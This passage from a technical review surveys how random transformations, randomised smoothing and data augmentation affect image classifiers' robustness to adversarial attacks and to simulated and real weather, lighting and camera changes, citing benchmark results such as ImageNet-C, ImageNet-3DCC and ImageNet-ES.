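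Each trial trained a network on 10 or 20% of the data and scored it by its accuracy under a weak attack. A trial took almost an hour, and a search of up to 160 trials took about two days on two GPUs. The final version for Imagenette drew 14 operations from a list of 18 and had a clean accuracy of 89.0%. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, reports 96.9% for a pretrained ResNet-34, the same type of network, without any such defence. The carefully tuned defence therefore lost roughly eight points of clean accuracy, though the search was not designed to minimise that loss.

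The loss of clean accuracy depended heavily on the kind of transformation. When Sitawarin and colleagues used one group of transformations at a time, clean accuracy was 80.9% with noise, 83.6% with lossy compression and 88.4% with geometric changes. Blur, colour changes, edge filters and stylisation all left it between 94 and 98%. The strengths of different operations have no common scale, so these results do not give a general ranking. On CIFAR-10, longer chains of transformations generally lowered clean accuracy. Training on four altered copies of each image instead of one raised it, but using more than four made no significant difference.

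### The invariance trade-off

Classifiers that apply random transformations at prediction time need training on transformed images to keep their clean accuracy. This training makes them more invariant, meaning their predictions change less when the transformation changes. Gao and colleagues found that it also removes the protection. A transformation can't stop an attack if the classifier makes the same prediction with or without it.

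They prove this for a simple two-class case. The input is a single number $x$, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The best classifier checks whether $x$ is above zero. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker may then shift $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. The table applies their formulas with $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The last column is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

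| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Random shift, threshold still at 0 | 71.1 | 85.7 |
| Random shift, threshold moved to 1 by training | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| The same, with a vote over very many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 |

The random shift initially lowers accuracy and adds some protection. Training recovers part of the lost accuracy and voting recovers the rest, at which point the classifier behaves exactly as it would without the defence.

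Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. With chains of up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette, training on the transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. The protection also weakened with random pixel noise, but did not disappear.

The trade-off matters less for weather and blur, because they aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. In these cases, developers want training to produce invariance. But the result suggests that applying a transformation at prediction time helps little if the network has already been trained to be invariant to it. DynTTA's small benefit for the AugMix-trained network is consistent with this.

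### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote over random copies, but uses the result to calculate how much an image could change without affecting the predicted class. The first versions added random noise to the pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended the method to random changes in a transformation's parameter, such as the angle of a rotation or the distance of a shift.

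The simplest version requires that the amounts of repeated transformations add together. For example, shifting a picture 10 pixels to the right and then 5 more is the same as shifting it 15, if the program handles the edges suitably. The smoothed classifier shifts the picture by random amounts $\beta$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often across these shifts. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up.

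Now suppose that the picture arrives already shifted by an unknown distance $\gamma$. The total shift is then normal with mean $\gamma$ instead of 0. The effect on the vote depends on which shifts produce which label, and the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable arrangement. For a shift to the right, this is the one in which the winning label occurs only for the leftmost shifts and the runner-up only for the rightmost. The two probabilities then become

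$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\gamma}{s}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\gamma}{s}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) = 0.84$, because 80% of the distribution lies below 0.84. The winner stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \gamma/s$ is larger than $\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \gamma/s$, which means that $\gamma$ must be smaller than

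$$r = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If $s = 20$ pixels and the classifier labels 80% of the shifted copies "goldfinch" and 15% "canary", then $r = 10 \times (0.84 + 1.04) = 18.8$ pixels. At exactly that distance, both labels have a probability of 46% in the worst case. For any smaller shift, the answer is certain to remain "goldfinch". That label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the guarantee covers the whole required range.

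A larger $s$ increases $r$ only if the top label keeps a large enough lead in the votes. Doubling $s$ to 40 pixels would double $r$ to 37.6 if the probabilities did not change. But larger shifts move more of the bird out of the picture. If they changed the top two labels' vote shares to 60% and 30%, $r$ would fall to $20 \times (0.25 + 0.52) = 15.6$ pixels. If they pushed the correct label into second place, the classifier would misclassify the original image, and clean accuracy would fall.

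The number of copies also limits the guaranteed range, because the program estimates $p_A$ from a sample and must use a cautious lower limit. If every copy gets the same label and the required confidence is 99.9%, then with 100 copies the lower limit on $p_A$ is 93.3% and the guaranteed range is at most $1.5\,s$. With 100,000 copies, the range is at most about $3.8\,s$, so a thousand times the computation multiplies it by only about 2.5.

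### Guarantees on ImageNet

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to different transformations, an approach it calls transformation-specific smoothing. Gaussian blur fits the theory well because the squared widths of successive blurs add, so a blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5. A blur can't have a negative width, so Li and colleagues draw the squared width from an exponential distribution, which produces only positive numbers and gives a longer guaranteed range than the alternatives they tried.

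They measured how the smoothing strength affects clean and certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of these pictures correctly.

| Required guarantee | Smoothing strength | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness changes up to 40% | 0.3 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| | 0.4 | 72.2 | 70.0 |
| | 0.5 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
| Shifts up to 100 pixels | 20 pixels | 70.0 | 0.0 |
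| | 30 pixels | 72.6 | 50.0 |
| | 40 pixels | 70.0 | 55.4 |
| Gaussian blur up to width 6 | Mean squared width 5 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| | Mean squared width 10 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| | Mean squared width 20 | 53.2 | 48.4 |
| Rotations up to 30° | Pixel noise 0.25 | 55.6 | 9.8 |
| | Pixel noise 0.5 | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| | Pixel noise 1.0 | 32.2 | 20.0 |

The sampling limit explains the first result for shifts. Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which capped the certified range at about 76 pixels when $s = 20$ pixels, so no image could be certified for a 100-pixel shift. With $s = 30$ pixels, the cap rose to 114 pixels, and half the images were certified for that shift.

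For most transformations, stronger smoothing lowers clean accuracy, while certified accuracy first rises and then falls. The loss in clean accuracy varies widely by transformation. At the middle setting, it is about two points for a guarantee against brightness changes and 15 points for one against blur.

Rotation lowers accuracy by 28 points because it doesn't fit the theory. Rotating a picture means computing new pixel values at positions between the old ones, and the rounding and averaging leave small errors. Turning a picture by 15° twice therefore gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30° once, so the simple formula for $r$ doesn't apply to the angle.

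Li and colleagues avoid this problem by smoothing with pixel noise instead of random angles. Their program rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles between −30° and 30°. At each angle it takes a vote over noisy copies, which guarantees that the label stays the same under any sufficiently small pixel change. It then checks that the picture at every angle in between differs from a neighbouring sample by less than the change the guarantee covers. The noise has to be strong to cover these gaps, and strong noise sharply lowers clean accuracy. The procedures usually took 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

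The certified accuracy of 30.4% for rotations within 30° was well above earlier results, but this stronger guarantee did not mean better accuracy in practice. Li and colleagues tested each image at random rotations and scored the networks on the most harmful angle. The smoothed network classified 37.8% of images correctly, and the ordinary network 40.0%. When the search for harmful angles adapted to each network, the figures were 37.8% and 37.0%.

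Voting over random angles can work well when no guarantee is needed. Fischer and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet network, with 76% accuracy and no extra training, on each picture at the worst of 100 random angles up to 30°. Its accuracy fell to 56%. Averaging over 1,000 randomly rotated copies of each picture brought it back to 76%. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure raised accuracy from 26% to 85%. They apparently chose the angles to fool the plain network rather than the vote, which makes the vote look better, and each ImageNet prediction took over five seconds. Still, these are large gains for a type of distortion the developer knows in advance.

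### Smoothed classifiers in fog

A guarantee against shifts or rotations does not cover weather. Li and colleagues trained and smoothed a network with a combination of Gaussian blur, shifts, and brightness and contrast changes, then tested it on the usual corruptions at their highest severity.

| Network | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 (%) | ImageNet-C, severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.9 | 18.3 |
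| AugMix | 65.6 | 25.7 |
| Transformation-specific smoothing | 67.4 | 21.9 |

Smoothing narrowly beat AugMix on the small images but clearly lost to it on the large ones. The comparison favours smoothing because its brightness and contrast changes are also test corruptions, and its Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur.

The guarantees from smoothing with pixel noise weaken much more under some corruptions than others. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues measured the average guaranteed range on CIFAR-10-C, counting mislabelled images as zero. The range held up fairly well under noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, but dropped sharply under brightness changes, fog, frost, snow and low contrast, by up to 54.0% between clean images and the highest severity. Networks trained in three different ways all showed this pattern.

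The likely cause is the noise training that smoothing depends on. Yin and colleagues found that such training can make networks more sensitive to coarse changes such as fog. Sun and colleagues confirmed this by adding one wave at a time to the images. The guaranteed range was long for fine waves and short for broad ones. They also point out that other robust networks keep high accuracy on the same foggy images, so the corruptions are not simply too difficult.

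Their remedy, FourierMix, is a form of data augmentation that alters coarse and fine detail in equal proportion. It splits the image into waves, each with an amplitude $A$ (how strong the wave is) and a phase $P$ (where its stripes lie), and changes both at random:

$$A' = A \cdot U(1-s_A,\,1+s_A), \qquad P' = P + \eta .$$

Here $U(1-s_A, 1+s_A)$ is a uniform random factor, and $\eta$ is normal noise cut off at $\pm s_P$. Multiplying the amplitudes changes strong broad waves and weak fine ones by the same percentage, whereas ordinary noise mainly disturbs the fine ones. The phase carries most of the information about what the picture shows, so cutting off the noise keeps the content recognisable. FourierMix then blends the result with rotated, shifted or otherwise moved copies, much as AugMix does.

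The network also trains with two consistency losses. One penalises different predictions for noisy versions of the same copy, and the other penalises differences between the copies. Sun and colleagues report significantly longer guaranteed ranges than with earlier augmentation methods across several corruption benchmarks. FourierMix lengthens the guarantee against further pixel noise on an image that is already foggy, but it does not certify that fog will leave the label unchanged. Developers have to choose $s_A$, $s_P$, the noise level and the weights of the two losses, and each training step processes six noisy versions of every image.

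## Whether the gains hold in real weather, light and cameras

Almost all the results so far come from photographs that a program corrupted after they were taken. Real fog and darkness change the light that reaches the camera, so a classifier that does well on ImageNet-C may still fail outdoors.

### What simulated corruptions leave out

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, simulate this with the standard optical model:

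$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1-t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)} .$$

Here $R(x)$ is the brightness of the clear image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance from the camera, and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. The factor $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog.

If $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre, fog lets through 74% of the light from a van 10 metres away, but only 5% from one 100 metres away. If the van is white and its body is 0.6 brighter than its dark windows, on a scale from 0 to 1, that difference shrinks to 0.44 at 10 metres and to 0.03 at 100 metres, where the windows are almost invisible. The fog in ImageNet-C doesn't depend on distance, so it would weaken the contrast about equally in both cases. This matters more for street scenes than for typical ImageNet photographs, in which one object often fills the picture.

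Real blur also depends on distance, but ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture in the same way. When a camera moves sideways, near objects smear more than distant ones, and a badly focused lens blurs only what is outside its focal range. Becker and colleagues add that blur from a lens, from movement and from image-processing software can look alike but have different causes, so a network that handles one kind may fail on another.

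Other differences arise inside the camera. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe three settings that control how bright a photograph is:

- ISO is the sensor's sensitivity to light. Raising it brightens the picture but can add noise.
- Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light. A longer exposure brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves.
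- Aperture is the size of the lens opening. A wider one lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

Capturing more light adds noise or blur, so a photograph taken at dusk is often dark, noisy and blurred at once. ImageNet-C and the object-detection benchmark that Becker and colleagues built both test these problems separately. Testing every pair of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at every combination of severities would take 2,625 versions of each photograph instead of 75, which helps explain why the benchmarks leave out combinations.

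### 3D Common Corruptions

Kar and colleagues built 20 corruptions, most of which account for the scene's geometry. They include fog that thickens with distance, blur that varies with distance, and shadows from added lamps. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so the researchers used a neural network to estimate distances in its photographs.

One study compared its simulated focus blur with images from Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program, to check its realism. A network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for the ordinary defocus blur in ImageNet-C. But After Effects also simulates blur, so this doesn't establish that the study's blur matches that of a real lens.

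On ImageNet-3DCC, the ImageNet version of the benchmark, augmentation still helped, though often less than on ImageNet-C. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment reduced the mean corruption error significantly more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. Adversarial noise training beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC, perhaps partly because noise makes up a fifth of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

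AutoAugment's gain was about the same on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C, while AugMix's was smaller. Yang and colleagues tested several ResNet-50s on both benchmarks, including one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off signals inside the network and has little effect on corruption robustness. Compared with that network, AutoAugment lowered mCE by 3.2 points on ImageNet-C and 3.3 on ImageNet-3DCC, and AugMix lowered it by 4.7 and 3.3 points respectively.

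Kar and colleagues also used their corruptions for training. The three networks predict which way each visible surface faces, and all of them first trained on the same large collection of scenes. Lower numbers are better, and the last column gives the angular error on ordinary photographs.

| Extra training images | ImageNet-C corruptions | 3D corruptions | After Effects blur | Ordinary photographs |
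|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| ImageNet-C and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on the ImageNet-C corruptions cut the error by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on the 3D ones. Adding 3D corruptions to the training lowered both errors. However, the 3D test shared depth blur, camera motion and lighting changes with the 3D training images, and the After Effects test consisted of depth blur. Kar and colleagues report no loss on ordinary photographs, but the error there was about one unit higher than after training on the ImageNet-C corruptions alone. They warn that results on this set can vary a lot.

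### The dispute over natural photographs

Relative mCE corrects for a network's clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, make a similar correction for natural photographs with a measure they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on the usual test images and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new ones. The function $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on the new images for a given $\text{acc}_1$, based on 78 networks trained in standard ways. Suppose networks with 76% accuracy on the usual images typically reach 63% on the new ones, and those with 78% reach 65.5%. A training method that raises a network from the first pair of figures to the second improves its accuracy on both sets of images,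 but the network's effective robustness is still zero.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original collection process, ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes, and frames from videos. Among networks that weren't trained in a standard way, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation there. Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but networks trained on those two did not have substantial effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

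Training on much more data helped most, but not reliably. The best networks trained this way gained one or two points of effective robustness, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images gained none.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced DeepAugment. They collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". The table compares the errors of ResNet-50s trained in different ways on these photographs with their errors on the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

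| Training | Simulated blur, error (%) | Real blur, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Stylised images | 61 | 56.7 |
| Pretraining on ten times more labelled images | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

Every method that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur, and the methods ranked in a similar order, but the gains on real blur were much smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur. Its clean accuracy was slightly below that of the standard network, so better recognition in general can't explain the 7-point gain on real blur.

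The simulated gains may also look large because severe artificial blur leaves more errors to correct. The Flickr photographs have no sharp originals, so nobody can match the two sets by strength of blur. With only 1,000 photographs, differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to be meaningful. A larger network, ResNet-152, reached an error of 54.3% on the real photographs without any of these transformations, as good as DeepAugment or AugMix alone.

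Augmentation helped much less with other changes, such as a different camera or country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View pictures, all taken with a new camera system in North America. The standard network's error was 27.2% on pictures of the same kind, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera system and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered all three errors by about one percentage point, so it improved accuracy slightly but hardly improved robustness. DeepAugment raised them by two to three points.

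The researchers disagree more about how far to generalise than about what they measured. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error on the artistic pictures in ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, and Taori and colleagues confirmed a large benefit there, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet were not designed to test blur, fog or poor light, so training a network to handle degraded images helps little on them.

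Taori and colleagues show that corruption robustness is not a general ability to handle unfamiliar photographs, but they don't show that it is useless in bad conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues show that part of it carries over to real blur, though this is not good evidence that it carries over to snow or darkness. The blur result is more relevant to a developer choosing transformations for an outdoor camera, who can still expect only a fraction of the benchmark gain.

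### When a transformation matches the real change

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared 19 methods on six image collections, training more than 85,000 models. Four collections showed simple artificial objects or toys. The other two were tissue images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in different places.

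The experiments varied how the training and test images differed. In some, a feature such as colour was a misleading clue to the label during training. In others, some values of the feature were rare or missing in training. For example, a network might be trained on red and blue shapes and then tested on green ones.

No method was always best. The usual ImageNet augmentation generally helped, while RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment were less consistent. Random colour changes were essential on two of the artificial datasets but hurt performance on the tissue images, where colour presumably carries information about the cells. The standard augmentation methods did poorly when the training set was small.

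Wiles and colleagues conclude that a transformation helps if it imitates a way the images really vary, and otherwise may waste the network's capacity. This agrees with the ImageNet-C-bar evidence that gains depend on how closely the transformations resemble the test corruptions. Where hand-made transformations failed, they recommend learning the transformation from examples of the change. In their tests, an image-to-image network trained this way worked best against misleading clues. The approach requires images labelled by condition, which a developer does not have for unforeseen weather.

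### Changing the light and the camera

Baek and colleagues tested real cameras under controlled conditions. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with two ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For each test picture and lighting condition, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 more, one for each combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures.

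In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 (trained the existing network further) on the originals of the 1,000 pictures set aside for validation, varying how they altered the images. All accuracies in the table are percentages on the same 200 classes.

| Fine-tuning images | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
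| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops and flips, half the images from the camera | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training with AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about six points but slightly lowered it on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on real photographs added six points on ImageNet-ES and almost nothing on ImageNet-C, but these photographs had an advantage because they were taken in the same room as the test images, with the same screen and lamps. The experiment is also a weak test of AugMix and DeepAugment because it used fewer training images than the million or more they are normally used with.

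A second experiment gave a more favourable result. Baek and colleagues tested a publicly available ResNet-50 fully trained with both methods, alongside networks of other sizes and designs. The columns show percentage accuracy on the original pictures, with automatic exposure, averaged over all manual settings, and at the best manual setting.

| Network | Original | Automatic | All manual | Best manual |
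|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 5 million parameters | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP, 632 million parameters | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Here the augmented network was 21 points more accurate than the standard one with automatic exposure and 11 points more accurate across the manual settings. It is unclear how much of this gain came from augmentation, because Baek and colleagues list the network as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. That may be a labelling mistake, since Hendrycks and colleagues released the network and report augmentation and this kind of pretraining as separate experiments. If it is a mistake, these results are the best evidence so far that augmentation helps with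 real exposure problems.

Changing the camera settings raised accuracy more than changing the training. For the standard ResNet-50, moving from automatic exposure to the best manual setting added 48 points, over twice the gain from switching to the augmented network. Even DINOv2 gained ten points from the change in exposure. EfficientNet-B0 with the best setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP has over 100 times as many parameters.

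These gains are an upper limit because the researchers identified the best setting from the test results, whereas a camera outdoors would have to find it without knowing the correct labels. Automatic exposure was also unusually bad here. It did worse than the average manual setting for most of the networks, possibly because a bright screen in a dark room produces a misleading light-meter reading. No single setting is right everywhere, since switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18 points at a fixed setting.

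The photographs that the networks classified best weren't always the ones that looked best to people. Some were so bright that a person would struggle to recognise the object. Judging the quality of training images by eye can be misleading for the same reason.

A screen gives off its own light, unlike most objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduces ImageNet-ES Diverse, a successor with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light, taken under six lighting conditions instead of two. The paper also presents Lens, a method that adjusts the camera's settings to each scene. The photographed objects are printed pictures, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Prints reflect light more like real objects do, but they are flat, so neither collection tests how shadows fall across a solid object or how fog thickens with distance.

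### Real fog, night, rain and snow

Tests in real bad weather are rarer. Yang and colleagues ran one on ACDC, a collection of street scenes photographed in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They tested the robust shallow layers that they obtain by freezing or rewinding, this time in networks that label every pixel.

With one such network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 36.2 to 39.9% on artificially corrupted street scenes but only from 42.4 to 42.5% on ACDC. It rose by 0.9 points on ACDC's night scenes and fell by 0.8 on its rain scenes. With another network, the gains were 3.1 points on the simulated corruptions and 0.7 on ACDC. Yang and colleagues weren't testing random transformations, but their results show that a gain of more than three points on simulated corruptions can shrink to less than one point in real conditions.

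### Large pretrained networks

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list changing light, weather and sensors among the conditions that foundation models have to handle. Foundation models are large networks trained on huge collections of images and then used for many tasks. In the ImageNet-ES results, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were far more accurate than the augmented ResNet-50, which raises the question of whether scale has made hand-chosen transformations unnecessary.

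Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two approaches on one large network, ResNeXt-101. One version was first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, with their hashtags as labels. Another was trained only on ImageNet, with DeepAugment and AugMix. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
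|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.3 | 66.7 | 42.5 | 10.2 |
| Instagram pretraining | 82.2 | 51.7 | 75.8 | 45.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 79.9 | 44.5 | 52.1 | 11.5 |

On simulated corruptions, augmentation helped more than training on a thousand times as many labelled images. On the artistic pictures and the difficult photographs, the extra data helped far more than augmentation. A developer with a large pretrained network may therefore still benefit from transformations chosen for fog or blur. Scale did not really replace such transformations either, because DINOv2 learned by comparing randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of images.

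The images in ImageNet-R, like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, may not be new to networks trained on web images. ImageNet's collectors excluded drawings and paintings, but Instagram is full of them, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was unfamiliar to the pretrained network. LAION-C, a 2025 benchmark, addresses this problem with six artificial distortions designed to be unusual even in web-scale collections. It is useful for measuring how a network handles something new, but its distortions are even less like weather than those in ImageNet-C.

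A network trained on thousands of foggy photographs is a good choice for a foggy road, but its benchmark score gives little idea of how it will handle a condition that was rare in its training data.

Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and found that most mild distortions hardly affected them. In the more visual of their two tests, between 64 and 90% of the mild distortions lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But turning the picture upside down lowered average accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 harshest distortions caused, and inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1. Part of the 10.3-point drop may not reflect real errors, because turning a picture over changes the correct answer to a question about what is above or below something.

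Larger models were not consistently more robust. In the Qwen family, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 26 points under the worst distortion, and the 30-billion-parameter model lost 29. Saxena and colleagues recommend training such models on more images that have been resized, bent, flipped or blurred. They did not test this, and they simulated all their distortions, including fog, snow and rain.

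Developers often fine-tune a large pretrained network on their own pictures, which can make it less robust. If all the new pictures are clear, the loss doesn't penalise the network for losing features that are useful in fog. Developers can avoid this by keeping the network fixed and training only a simple classifier on top, as in the DINOv3 tests, but accuracy on the new task may be lower.

Fine-tuning doesn't always erase the benefit, however. The Instagram network was fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and its mCE was still 15 points lower than that of the same network without the Instagram data. Fine-tuning on the right pictures can also add robustness. In the ImageNet-ES experiment, replacing half of a very small set of clean pictures with real photographs taken under varied light and camera settings produced a gain of six points.
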